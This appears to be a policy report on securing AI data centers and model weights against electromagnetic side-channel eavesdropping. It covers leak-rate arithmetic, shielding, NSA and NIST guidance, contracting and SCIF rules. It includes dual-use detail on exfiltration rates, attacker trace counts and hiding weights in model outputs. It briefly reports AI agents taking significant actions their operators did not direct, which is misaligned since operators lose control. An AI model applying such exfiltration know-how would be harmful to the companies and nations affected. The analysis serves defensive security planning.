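A model with a trillion eight-bit weights takes up one terabyte. An attacker reading a leak of 1,000 bits per second would need about 250 years to copy the model, but only a quarter of a second to copy a 256-bit key. Copying the model in a month would require a leak of about three million bits per second.

A rate of 1,000 bits per second is a high estimate of how fast an attacker could extract data. In the table above, recovering a key behind 20 decibels of shielding takes about five minutes of recording, or roughly one bit per second, even if the attacker can reuse the same traces for every byte.

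Physics also limits how fast a side channel can leak data. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) applies the Shannon–Hartley theorem, C = B × log₂(1 + S/N), where C is the maximum number of bits per second a channel can carry, B is the width of its frequency range in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. A channel two million hertz wide, with a signal 40 decibels below the noise, can carry at most about 290 bits per second. Another 20 decibels of shielding would reduce this limit to about three.

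Only a purpose-built transmitter gets close to that limit, and an accidental leak carries much less. MIRI cites an experiment in which software made ordinary memory chips send 100,000 bits per second through 15 centimeters of concrete. At that rate, sending a terabyte would take two and a half years, and sending a key would take less than three milliseconds. An attacker would first have to get such software onto the machine.

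Emanations therefore threaten encryption keys and passwords more than other secrets, although someone who steals a key still needs the encrypted file. Electromagnetic attacks on keys have also been more successful at a distance, as in the attack on a closed server from five meters away.

A research idea, such as a training method described in 10,000 characters, is about 80,000 bits and would take 80 seconds to leak at 1,000 bits per second. An accelerator does not emit such a description, but an engineer's screen might while displaying it. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) similarly consider it impractical to take a full set of weights through a side channel because of the size, and more feasible to take ideas, keys and credentials. Their examples include an attack that reads a phone's screen from its electromagnetic signal.

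Full sets of weights are the least exposed, but Horvath and colleagues point out one exception. Many companies adapt a publicly available model by training a small add-on, and an eavesdropper who has the public model needs only the add-on. An add-on of a million 16-bit numbers would leak in under five hours at 1,000 bits per second. The leading AI companies train their own models from scratch, so this matters more to their smaller customers and competitors.

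### From the laboratory to a data center

None of the electromagnetic experiments used a data-center accelerator. Such chips usually sit under heavy cooling equipment, inside metal servers and racks. Correlation requires known inputs, but these chips process requests from many customers together, so an eavesdropper who typed one of the prompts would not know the others. The models they run are also hundreds or thousands of times larger than Llama 3.2 1B. Companies split such models across many chips, so a probe over one chip would pick up only part of a model.

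Neighboring machines add noise, which makes any one machine's signal harder to isolate. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) models an array in which the attacker targets one calculating unit and all the others interfere. The signal-to-noise ratio falls as the array grows. If all the units emit equally strong, independent signals, the number of traces the attacker needs rises in proportion to the number of units. By that rule, running 10,000 accelerators together would hide each one about as well as 40 decibels of shielding. This gives some support to the CRS memo's suggestion that crowded data centers hide individual machines.

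The comparison overstates the defender's advantage, however, because an antenna picks up stronger signals from nearby machines than from distant ones. In open air, the signal from a rack five meters away is 20 decibels stronger than the signal from an identical rack at 50 meters. An attacker can also counter noise by recording more traces. *SystemC Model of Power Side-Channel Attacks Against AI Accelerators* (2023) found that, in a simulated AI accelerator, enough noise made the correct weight indistinguishable from wrong ones, but more traces improved the attacker's chances. Horvath and colleagues showed that parallel work on the same weights inside a single GPU can strengthen the signal for an attacker who knows all the inputs.

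Distance makes more difference. A data center may have 100 meters between its servers and the fence, compared with one meter in the graphics card experiment. In open air, the extra distance would weaken the signal by 40 decibels and raise the number of traces needed from two million to 20 billion. Recording them at 1,000 traces per second would take almost eight months, and the experiment identified only one weight while assuming seven others. A building that blocked another 40 decibels would extend the recording time to more than 6,000 years. MIRI notes that some enclosures built to an NSA specification block about 100 decibels. A larger antenna would recover part of the loss, and Horvath and colleagues expect that greater distances would require a specialized one.

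An attacker could avoid most of these obstacles by hiding a receiver inside the building, as the Soviet Union did in the American embassy in Moscow. But anyone who can do that may also be able to bribe an administrator, remove a disk or install an interposer.

Most attackers have easier ways to steal an AI company's secrets than listening to its chips from outside. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal research ideas from an AI company. The experts worried most about people, including employees who say too much at conferences or in casual conversation. They judged several methods feasible even for an amateur with $1,000, such as using exposed passwords or badly configured systems. A company that has not guarded against these methods would gain little from a shielded room. The report introduces shielding only at the fourth of its five security levels,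 which is meant to stop the standard operations of leading state agencies.

The experts disagreed about whether shielding is worth the money even in that case. Some from ordinary cybersecurity questioned the need for it or the cost, while most from intelligence considered it essential against the most capable states. The intelligence experts may know of better attacks than any in the open literature, or they may just be used to working in shielded rooms. Published experiments cannot show which explanation is right, because they cover only what university laboratories have achieved with a few researchers and commercial equipment.

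## How intelligence agencies advise AI companies and test their models

If intelligence agencies know of better attacks on hardware than university laboratories have published, an AI company benefits only when an agency shares some of that knowledge. A company with no government contract can read the NSA's published guidance, let the agency test its models and receive private briefings about foreign spies. The guidance contains almost nothing about signals leaking from hardware, the tests measure how well a model can hack, and outsiders cannot see the briefings.

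### What the White House has asked of the agencies

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and NIST to work with industry to create new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The request appears in a passage on military and intelligence data centers, but a company training a commercial model could follow the same standards if the agencies published them.

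President Trump gave the NSA a more direct duty toward companies on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The NSA's AI security center, the director of national intelligence and the heads of the Defense and Energy Departments had until October 3 to act. They "shall develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI. The partnerships may include:

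- sharing threat intelligence
- joint exercises in which friendly testers attack AI systems
- help with vetting staff
- joint security research too demanding for companies to do by themselves
- "enhancing the physical and cyber security of our Nation's data centers"
- technical support like that for defense suppliers.

The center's web page describes work mainly for government systems and the defense industry, so this widens its role to companies that sell nothing to the military. But companies can decline, and because the list covers only what a partnership "may include," an agency could meet its duty by giving threat briefings, without sending an engineer to inspect a server room.

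The assignment includes hardware, because the memorandum defines AI security to cover everything from chips and servers to finished applications. The memorandum does not contain the words "emanation," "TEMPEST" or "side channel."

Other duties in the memorandum concern the government's own systems. White House officials had 90 days to draw up a computing roadmap with the NSA and other agencies, which should include "advanced AI computing facilities with the appropriate high security requirements." The memorandum does not specify those requirements. The NSA and other agencies must also write "baseline AI security practices for the national security enterprise," meaning the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. They must submit test methods for high-security AI systems "at appropriate classification levels," and a classified annex was due within 90 days. Companies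 could adopt the baseline practices once the government publishes them. Any detailed guidance on signal leakage is more likely to be in the classified documents.

The memorandum also makes foreign AI technology, including hardware, a priority for intelligence collection. This gives the NSA a reason to advise a few companies privately instead of publishing countermeasures that foreign laboratories could copy.

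All these duties rest on the president's instructions, which a successor can withdraw. NSPM-11 itself replaced a memorandum on the same subject from President Biden.

### Published guidance

Anyone can download and use the NSA's AI guides, including suppliers and employees without a clearance. The agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with two other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Agencies from eight countries, including the NSA and New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), signed NCSC-NZ's March 2026 guide on buying AI components, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*. In October 2026, NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and critical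 infrastructure.

| Guide | Main subject | Hardware | Leaking signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data security, May 2025 | Altered, unreliable or exposed training data | Part of three of the ten recommended practices | Nothing |
| Supply chain, March 2026 | Data, models and software from outside suppliers | Less than one page of 16 | Nothing |
| Incidents, October 2026 | AI agents that act without instructions | None of the ten practices is devoted to it | None of the ten practices is devoted to them |

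Some large training datasets are lists of web addresses, and the data security guide explains how an attacker can buy a lapsed address and replace the content there. The NSA and its partners estimate that gaining enough control of a dataset to do damage often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 in one case. These figures come from research that was already public. The guide contains no comparable estimate for an attack on hardware.

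Its three hardware measures would do little against emanations. One is to process data in secure enclaves, the kind of isolated environment that Battering RAM and TEE.fail defeated later in 2025, although both attacks required opening the server. Another is to use storage devices that meet FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for cryptographic modules, which no longer mentions TEMPEST. The third is to erase drives before reusing or discarding them.

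The supply chain guide recommends treating AI hardware "like any other integrated technology." Companies should accept drivers and firmware (the software built into a device) only with the maker's digital signature. They should also check a machine's software as it starts, keep logs and manage their machines through a separate network. These steps make it harder for an intruder to take control of an accelerator but don't change the signals it leaks. The agencies reason that AI systems face mostly the same risks as other computers because they run on broadly similar hardware. The physics of leaking signals is the same, but few other computers hold a file that a foreign intelligence service wants as much as a leading company's model weights, so an attack that isn't worth the trouble elsewhere might be worth it here.

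Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called the October guide the government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed environments in which companies test models. The guide deals with a different danger, incidents in which an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, takes a significant action that neither its operator nor "any adversarial source" directed. This definition excludes foreign intelligence operations, but some of the practices could still help against spies. The NSA lists agents that move sensitive data to unauthorized systems among the dangers, and a company that monitors for this might also notice a person stealing data. The guide also encourages companies to pass information to the agencies by recommending that they notify the government of incidents.

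The guides' limited coverage of hardware has ordinary explanations. The data security guide is mainly for organizations that use AI, and the NSA (2025) recommended it especially to the military and its suppliers. A hospital that runs a chatbot, for example, has little reason to worry that someone will use an antenna to pick up signals from its hardware. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) says the supply chain guide began as an Australian publication, which the other agencies helped to revise and expand. If any one of eight governments wanted to keep a fact secret, it would probably have been left out.

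The NSA's online library also has a separate series on protecting military microelectronics from adversary influence, a threat closer to tampering than to eavesdropping. Some documents in the library have access requirements, so the agency may have written more than its public guides show.

All three guides are voluntary for AI companies. A company that followed every recommendation would be harder to hack but would still not know how much shielding it needed.

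### Testing the models

In the testing program, a company gives the government access to a model and may receive an assessment of it. President Trump set up the program on June 2, 2026, with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" that measures a model's cyber capabilities, such as how well it can break into computers. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." The NSA's director decides which models qualify.

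Companies can then choose whether to take part. They may ask the government whether an unfinished model meets the threshold. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They may also help choose which partners get it early. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

A company cannot opt out of the assessment itself, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out, and the agencies share results with developers only "as appropriate." Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA makes the decision through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest." The law firm Ropes & Gray stressed in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the decision belongs to the head of an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. In *AI Executive Order Creates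 Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), the law firm Cooley contrasted the secret threshold with the European Union's public criteria for classifying AI systems.

The government has a plausible reason to keep the test questions secret. If it published them, companies could train their models on them, and the questions might reveal software flaws that the NSA knows about. The argument for keeping the threshold secret is weaker, because the government could publish the score a model must reach without publishing the questions.

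In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." He did not name the companies involved in the discussions or confirm that any had handed over an unreleased model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. It was unclear whether the testing program was fully running.

"Access" could mean several arrangements with different hardware security risks. If the NSA sends questions to a model through the company's service, the weights stay in the company's data center. If the agency runs a copy inside a government system, the weights are in two places and a spy can target the less secure one. The executive order requires protection for models that companies share, including against insiders, but sets no specific rule on emissions.

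Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are not part of the program. The White House told developers this in August, on the same day that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted the world to adopt American open models. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) raises the question of how the government would then assess their risks. The NSA can download such a model once it is released, when it is also available to everyone else.

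The agency also has its own uses for the models. Defense One cited a New York Times report that the NSA was experimenting with a version of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws. According to the report, the agency was using it to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Kosiba therefore wants access partly to get the agency better tools.

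NIST's AI center tests models under separate voluntary agreements with AI companies. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before their release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Published results would give outsiders something to compare with the NSA's secret tests. But in June, Senator Budd's office sent a letter about reports that the center had been told to stop publishing its findings (*CAISI Letter*, 2026).

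The NSA's benchmark does not measure how well a company protects a model. As the order describes the program, a company could complete it without anyone from the NSA visiting its data center. The agencies could still use the list of covered models to decide which companies need security help first, since a model that is unusually good at hacking is an especially attractive target for theft.

### Private warnings

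The executive order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the Treasury forms in consultation with the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse looks for flaws, confirms them and coordinates the distribution of patches. A patch is a convenient way to pass on sensitive knowledge, because a company can install it without learning who found the flaw or how. Leaking signals are harder to handle this way. A power cable that carries signals out of a server room can't be patched, so someone has to tell the company what to filter and by how much.

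In its most direct public warning, the NSA told Axios on December 8, 2026, that it was working with AI companies to defend them against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026). The statement appeared to respond to reports that NSA pressure had led the companies to pause cryptography research, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026).

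This confirms that the agency considers the threat real and current. A security manager could use it to argue for a larger budget, but not to design shielding. The passages that Axios and Reuters quoted do not specify a foreign service, method of attack or number of attempts, or show whether anyone has tried to pick up signals from an AI data center.

The warning also applies to attacks that don't require an antenna. A spy can recruit an employee, the kind of risk that most worried the experts in the RAND study of research theft. The White House memorandum's instruction on partnerships names only one attack, malicious distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. The attacker collects those answers through the ordinary service and needs no physical access to the hardware.

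A private briefing could be far more useful. Suppose a company has planned its shielding on the assumption that an eavesdropper must stay outside the fence, 100 meters from the servers. If the NSA knew that a foreign service had operated a receiver 10 meters from the equipment in a similar building, the company would need 20 decibels more attenuation to be equally safe. The NSA could explain the case to cleared employees, or it could give the whole company a sanitized requirement to add 20 decibels, without the reason, which the company could pass straight to the builder.

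The NSA has not said publicly whether it gives this kind of advice. It said it was "collaborating with the labs" but did not name them, so it is also unclear whether smaller developers, chipmakers or data center builders take part. A company that receives a briefing cannot publish it for outside experts to check, and may not be able to compare it with what a competitor was told.

The lack of advice on emanations in the public guides is weak evidence about the danger. The NSA would leave the subject out if it thought attacks on AI data centers were impractical, but also if it knew of a practical attack and wanted to protect or use it. To tell Wyden and Brown whether the government could release more, GAO's auditors would need to know which of these is true and what the NSA already tells AI companies in private.

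## How government contracts and contractors carry security practice to AI data centers

A government contract can specify how much shielding an AI company's servers need, which the NSA's public guides do not. Officials who have read the restricted standards can write a requirement for a particular building, inspect the result and withhold approval if it falls short. The company has to meet the requirement even if nobody on its staff is allowed to read the reasons for it.

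### Hosting a Secret workload

The Defense Department sorts cloud services by the sensitivity of the information they hold. If an AI company that has only sold a chatbot to the public agrees to run its model for an Army office on reports classified Secret, the service falls under Impact Level 6, which covers classified information up to Secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs military networks, sets out the rules in its guide, the *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025).

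The company cannot get its service approved first and look for a customer afterwards. Approval requires a cleared building, and a building can only get its clearance through a contract that involves classified work. The steps run roughly in this order:

1. A Defense Department office sponsors the service and signs a contract. The contract comes with a form, the DD-254, that specifies the classified access the work requires.
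2. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) clears the company and its facility.
3. An accredited outside assessor checks the service against the required security controls, and DISA and DCSA review the results.
4. DISA grants a provisional authorization, which covers this one service and not the whole company.
5. An official responsible for the Army's system accepts the remaining risk.

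A company that already has a cleared facility from another contract can start at the third step, which gives established contractors an advantage over AI developers with no defense work.

The controls combine the strictest set that civilian agencies use for cloud services, Defense Department additions and, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, an overlay for classified information. The servers must connect to the military's Secret network and be separate from those that serve the public, but DISA expects them to be an exact or close copy of the company's commercial service. The company can therefore reuse its server designs and software, and most of what the contract adds is the approved building, closed network and separate staff around them.

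Everyone with access to the systems needs at least a Secret clearance. Administrators who could do damage across the government need the deeper background investigation used for Top Secret. Cleaners who enter the server rooms need a background investigation or an escort. The company must also have at least five people who have passed the deeper investigation, so they can attend higher-level meetings with the government. Since this minimum is so low, perhaps only a few employees of a large company ever hear about a threat in detail.

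DISA's guide also says that if a cloud company wants to manage encryption keys for military customers, the NSA can evaluate its key service. The evaluation takes at least three months and ends with a recommendation about the risk. The checks DISA lists cover web flaws, the design of the cloud and existing certifications. They do not include measuring emissions, even though keys are the secrets most exposed to an eavesdropper.

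### The clause on compromising emanations

The Pentagon's purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), contain a clause on leaking signals. Under DFARS's *Contract clauses*, contracting officers must include it when they buy information technology that needs protection against compromising emanations. Not every contract for Secret work meets that condition. When one does, another section of the regulation makes the office that needs the service, here the Army's, supply the details:

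- the emissions standard the equipment must meet
- the markings it must carry
- how the government will inspect it
- the date until which its accreditation counts.

DFARS clause 252.239-7000, *Protection Against Compromising Emanations* (2019), requires a contractor to provide only equipment accredited to the NSA's 1992 laboratory standard or to another standard in the contract. Even if the accreditation is valid, the government can run its own tests after delivery, including where the equipment is installed. On-site tests matter because a server that passed in a laboratory may leak through a badly fitted cable in the building. If the government finds a fault within a year of installation, the contractor normally has to correct or replace the equipment at its own expense.

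The contract makes the standard's classified limits binding without stating them. An AI company that had never worked with the standard would have to hire a laboratory with access to it.

This arrangement suits AI hardware badly because chipmakers release new accelerators every year or two, and emissions measured from one model are a poor guide to those of the next. The Army could instead specify a standard that relies on a shielded room, so the company could change the servers without testing each one.

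The Pentagon last changed the clause in 2019 to update a reference to "the current TEMPEST standard," according to its *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* notice. That standard was then 27 years old. The clause was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in April 2026, under the title *Protection against compromising emanations* (2019). A contract can require a newer standard, but outsiders cannot tell whether any restricted standard deals specifically with AI accelerators.

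### Accrediting a SCIF

If an intelligence agency asks a company to run an AI model on the agency's most closely held reports, the company needs a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), not just a room approved for Secret work. The SCIF must be accredited under Intelligence Community Directive 705, which the director of national intelligence issued in 2010.

The agency must first sponsor the facility and confirm that it is needed. The company's site security manager writes a construction security plan, which covers who may work on the site and how to stop anyone from hiding a device in the building materials. An accrediting official at the agency approves the plan before construction starts. When the building is finished, the company submits a detailed checklist, and the official inspects the rooms and decides whether to accredit them. Any major changes after that also need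 approval.

A Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority, a government employee with special training, conducts a separate review for leaking signals. The reviewer looks at the equipment, the location and how much of the surrounding land the company controls, and recommends countermeasures. These might include metal foil in the walls, filters on power lines, or a nonconducting section in a metal pipe so that the pipe can't carry a signal outside.

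This review is probably the best chance for classified knowledge to reach the people who build an AI data center. The reviewer can consult reports on foreign eavesdropping that the company will never see and, based on them, tell the company to filter a certain cable. But the instruction applies only to that site, because the risk depends on location. A building next to a foreign consulate may need a great deal of extra shielding that the same building may not need in the middle of a large fenced property. So a company that had to line its SCIF with foil still does not know whether its commercial data centers need it.

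### The organizations with experience

Different organizations hold different parts of the know-how. A shielding manufacturer can build a metal room that weakens signals by 100 decibels, and measure the reduction, without knowing of any secret attack. A laboratory that tests equipment for the government needs to know the restricted limits, but not which foreign service prompted them.

Cloud companies know how to get large facilities approved and keep them running. In 2014, Amazon opened its first top-secret region, a group of data centers cut off from the internet, and in 2017 it opened its first Secret region. It added a second Secret region in 2025 and also operates two top-secret regions, according to Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* (2025).

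Federally funded research centers advise the government under long-term contracts. They can see more classified and commercially sensitive material than ordinary contractors can, and in return they must avoid conflicts of interest. The nonprofit MITRE runs several of these centers, RAND runs three for defense, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs Lincoln Laboratory.

The largest of the recent AI projects is Amazon's plan to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of new computing capacity for the US government, with construction starting in 2026. Agencies will be able to use Nvidia's accelerators and models such as Anthropic's Claude there. The total includes Amazon's GovCloud regions, which are for unclassified work, and Amazon did not announce how much of the capacity will be classified.

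On June 30, 2026, Amazon also began renting Secret-level computing to defense contractors for their own classified work. MeriTalk reported that Amazon had worked with DISA and DCSA for several years beforehand. The first customer was the weapons maker Northrop Grumman, and Amazon is offering up to $20 million in credits to attract others. Contractors used to build such systems themselves. If they rent instead, they save months of work, but fewer companies will know how to build a protected site.

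On the same day, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, announced a cloud, set up with Amazon, for secret nuclear information. The agency will first use it for its part of the Genesis Mission, a government program that applies AI to science (NNSA, 2026). NNSA belongs to the Department of Energy, whose order *Technical Security Program* (2015) puts TEMPEST in the same program as searches for hidden listening devices.

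The research centers have mostly contributed advice. *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE report by Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), selected controls for AI systems from NIST's general catalog because NIST had not yet revised the catalog for AI. Its summary concentrates on dangers such as poisoned training data and models of unknown origin. The report states that its views are MITRE's and not official policy. At MIT, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argued in *Securing Intelligence* that some uses require AI systems with no connection to outside networks. Disconnecting a computer stops ordinary hacking, but the computer still emits electromagnetic radiation.

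An AI developer can work for the military without learning much about government security practice. If its model runs in Amazon's classified region, the developer may supply only software, while Amazon deals with the inspectors. Contracts can also end, and a company that loses its last classified contract loses the sponsor through which it receives restricted advice. The Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for defense AI work in July 2025 (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). By September 2026 it was reportedly preparing to remove Anthropic from all its classified work within weeks (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

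### RAND's data center for running models

The Army's hypothetical supplier would run a copy of its ordinary service inside a protected building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) instead proposes designing the whole facility for security. The site would run finished models (inference) but not train any, and it is meant to reach Security Level 5.

The design divides the facility into isolated parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fiber and a detector at the other, so nothing can travel back. Engineers would also use mathematical proofs to check the rules for passing data between the parts.

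Users still have to receive answers, and an intruder who controlled the servers could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. Limiting the speed of the outgoing connection would slow the theft. At one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte of weights this way would take less than 12 days. At 10 kilobytes per second, which is still enough for thousands of characters of text each second, it would take more than three years.

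Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young explained the reasoning behind a similar design in March 2026. In Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, the work starts from the losses that the owner most wants to prevent, before considering particular attacks. They listed the steps by which a data center does its job, removed every step and feature it could do without, and set rules for what was left. The result is very restrictive:

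- The service runs intermittently, and users have to tolerate delays.
- The software is fixed, and there is no networking.
- The equipment is custom-made for this purpose.
- Few materials may enter the site.
- As few people as possible work there.

Comer and Young saw limited promise in the usual approach of adding controls to a general-purpose data center.

Some of these restrictions would also help against signal leakage. An emissions measurement stays valid longer if the hardware and software do not change, and a spy has fewer chances to bring in a receiver when there are few visitors and deliveries. But a data diode does not stop radio signals, so the site would still need shielding or distance.

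RAND considers the technology proven and says such facilities could be built today. It recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes to test whether the parts work together at an acceptable cost. RAND suggests using the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design would not suit a public chatbot, which has to answer millions of people within seconds and gets frequent updates.

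RAND funded the research from its own income and donations, without a government contract for the project. As a result, any company can read the proposal, but the proposal cannot contain the restricted emission limits that a company would receive through a contract.

### When sellers help set the need

A shielding manufacturer earns more if its customers believe they need 100 decibels of shielding instead of 60, and the customers cannot easily check the figure if the evidence is secret. Cloud companies with classified regions benefit from strict requirements that take years to meet, because these keep competitors away.

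A company that could profit from demand for AI security has already helped define the security levels that customers might pay to reach. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined the five levels in a 2024 RAND report. Five of the six worked at RAND, and the other, Dan Lahav, came from Pattern Labs, a private security company. A paper published by Anthropic describes Pattern Labs as working with AI developers, industry and governments. The RAND report discloses Lahav's employer, and Pattern Labs' involvement does not show that the levels are too strict.

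Defenders of such arrangements reply that few other people have the experience. This is a good argument when it comes to emanations, because little of the detailed knowledge is public. A committee that excluded everyone with a commercial interest would lose many of the people who have seen a shielded room fail a test and know why it failed.

Government projects limit the conflict of interest by having an official with nothing to sell review the countermeasures, though GAO's 1986 review showed that this doesn't always prevent waste. A company that builds a commercial data center has no such official, and the same supplier may both find the leaks and sell the fixes. The company could reduce the problem by paying one firm to measure the leaks and another to fix them.

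AI companies have the opposite bias. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that private firms are likely to spend too little on security because they do not bear the full cost of a breach. If a foreign government stole a model, much of the harm would be to national security and other companies. A standard written only by the companies that have to pay for it would probably be too weak.

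### Why commercial sites may not benefit

A company may run the same model weights for the Army and for the public. Shielding the Army site protects the Army's reports, but a spy who wants the weights can try the commercial site instead. To protect the weights, the company would also have to apply what it learned from the Army site to the commercial one.

Secrecy makes it difficult for contractors to carry security practice from classified sites to commercial data centers, because cleared engineers may not be free to explain the requirements to colleagues elsewhere. Classified and commercial versions of a model may also have to be kept separate. Kressel and colleagues advise treating a model as sensitive if it has changed after exposure to sensitive information, so a version that learned from Secret reports could not go back to the commercial side for study.

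Cost and delay are further obstacles to using these practices at commercial sites. The Army can pay for radio shielding through the contract price, but such shielding is unlikely to attract chatbot customers. DISA also requires 30 days' notice before a significant change to an authorized service. A commercial site that followed the same rule would update its systems more slowly than its competitors.

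Contractors can still carry some knowledge from classified projects to commercial ones. A construction manager who has built one SCIF knows that every cable and pipe through a shielded wall needs attention, and knows which suppliers make good filters. The manager's company can buy the same metal enclosure for a commercial site without asking the government, although it would have to guess how much attenuation to order. It would also have to decide early, because building in security from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only option, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Lessons from a classified project will therefore be of limited use to commercial data centers that are already built.

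## What published standards require against leaking signals

NIST's main catalog of security measures has a rule on emanations, but it doesn't specify how much attenuation a company needs, and companies can leave the rule out of their plans. The most demanding public text for AI companies is a 2026 draft from a nonprofit task force. It relies on exact limits from a 1992 document, but those limits are classified.

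### One sentence in NIST's catalog

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalog of controls, the individual measures an organization combines into its security plan. Control PE-19 covers emanations. STIG Viewer's *Information Leakage* reproduces an older wording that requires an organization to protect its system from "information leakage due to electromagnetic signals emanations." The current edition, Revision 5, keeps this requirement.

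PE-19 specifies no frequency range, distance, decibel figure or test, so an assessor could accept anything from an ordinary metal server case to a welded steel room. It also does not cover sound, although microphones have picked up the sounds of cipher machines since the 1950s.

Most organizations never have to consider PE-19 because it is in none of NIST's three control baselines, which cover systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage. The older edition gave it the priority code P0, which marked controls outside every baseline. Even a company that adopts the complete high baseline has no duty to control emanations unless it adds PE-19 itself.

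A stricter, optional extension, PE-19(1), requires an organization to follow national emissions security policies according to the security category or classification of its information. An Army office with Secret reports can do this because the policies cover Secret information. A company's model weights usually have no classification, so the company would have to decide which government rules to copy, and it may not be allowed to read them.

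### Tests for equipment that holds keys

FIPS 140-3, which NIST approved in 2019, covers cryptographic modules. These are the chips, devices and programs that encrypt data and hold encryption keys, the secrets most exposed to an eavesdropper.

FIPS 140-2, the 2001 predecessor of FIPS 140-3, described TEMPEST attacks and recommended shielding, but treated the attacks as outside its scope, so laboratories did not test for them. It also required modules to meet the government's limits on radio interference, although the monitors Van Eck tested had met similar limits and could still be read from the street. FIPS 140-3 dropped both the description of TEMPEST attacks and the interference limits.

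On paper, the new FIPS standard improves on the old one by adopting ISO/IEC 19790, an international standard with a section on non-invasive attacks. In these attacks, the attacker measures a module's timing, power use or electromagnetic field without opening it. FIPS grades modules from 1 to 4, on a scale unrelated to RAND's five levels. Modules at grades 3 and 4 are supposed to pass a test for these leaks.

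NIST has to approve the test first. Approved tests belong in a supplement, SP 800-140F, but the first edition, in March 2020, listed none. NIST drafted a revision in 2021. Manufacturers whose modules NIST approved in 2024 and 2025 still commonly marked the section as not applicable. They could describe any built-in protection under a different heading, for other attacks. A buyer of a grade 3 encryption device therefore knows that a laboratory checked its resistance to tampering, but not whether anyone measured how much of the key leaks out.

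A published test method does exist, in ISO/IEC 17825. The laboratory has the module encrypt one fixed text thousands of times and random texts thousands of times, and records a trace each time. It then compares the average signals of the two groups at every moment:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is a group's average signal, s² its variance and n its number of traces. If t is above 4.5 or below −4.5, the difference between the two averages is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the signal depends on the data. The laboratory does not need to know how an attacker would use the leak.

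The result depends heavily on the number of traces, which the 2016 edition set at 10,000 for grade 3 and 100,000 for grade 4. Suppose the two averages differ by 2% of the noise's standard deviation. With 100,000 traces, split equally between the groups, t is about 3.2 and the module passes, but with a million traces t is 10 and the leak is obvious. An attacker who records more traces than the laboratory did may therefore be able to exploit a module that passed. In 2019 the cryptographers Carolyn Whitnall and Elisabeth Oswald found serious problems in the 2016 edition's statistics. A revised edition came out in 2024.

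Even a good test of cryptographic modules would cover only part of an AI data center. The weights have to be unencrypted while an accelerator multiplies them, and an accelerator as a whole is not a cryptographic module.

### Standards for data centers

Guo and Tomlinson's July 2026 draft for NIST, SP 800-239, covers the computers in AI data centers. They mention side channels three times: as a risk in virtual machines, as a risk between customers who share hardware, and as a way to steal credentials from the small processors that let administrators control servers remotely. They do not mention emanations. Most of the protections they suggest are software, monitoring and security features built into chips.

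The draft is meant as a basis for later guidelines, so it has no binding requirements yet. Guo and Tomlinson plan to build on an existing NIST overlay for scientific supercomputers. An overlay adds to or adjusts a standard's controls for a particular use. Rules on shielding would fit better in NIST's separate work on buildings, power and cooling.

Ordinary data center standards don't address leaking signals either. BSI's *Information technology data centre facilities and infrastructures security systems* covers physical security, including protection against intruders and fire, but excludes electromagnetic compatibility from its scope. Rules on electromagnetic compatibility would be of limited use anyway, since the monitors van Eck eavesdropped on met interference limits.

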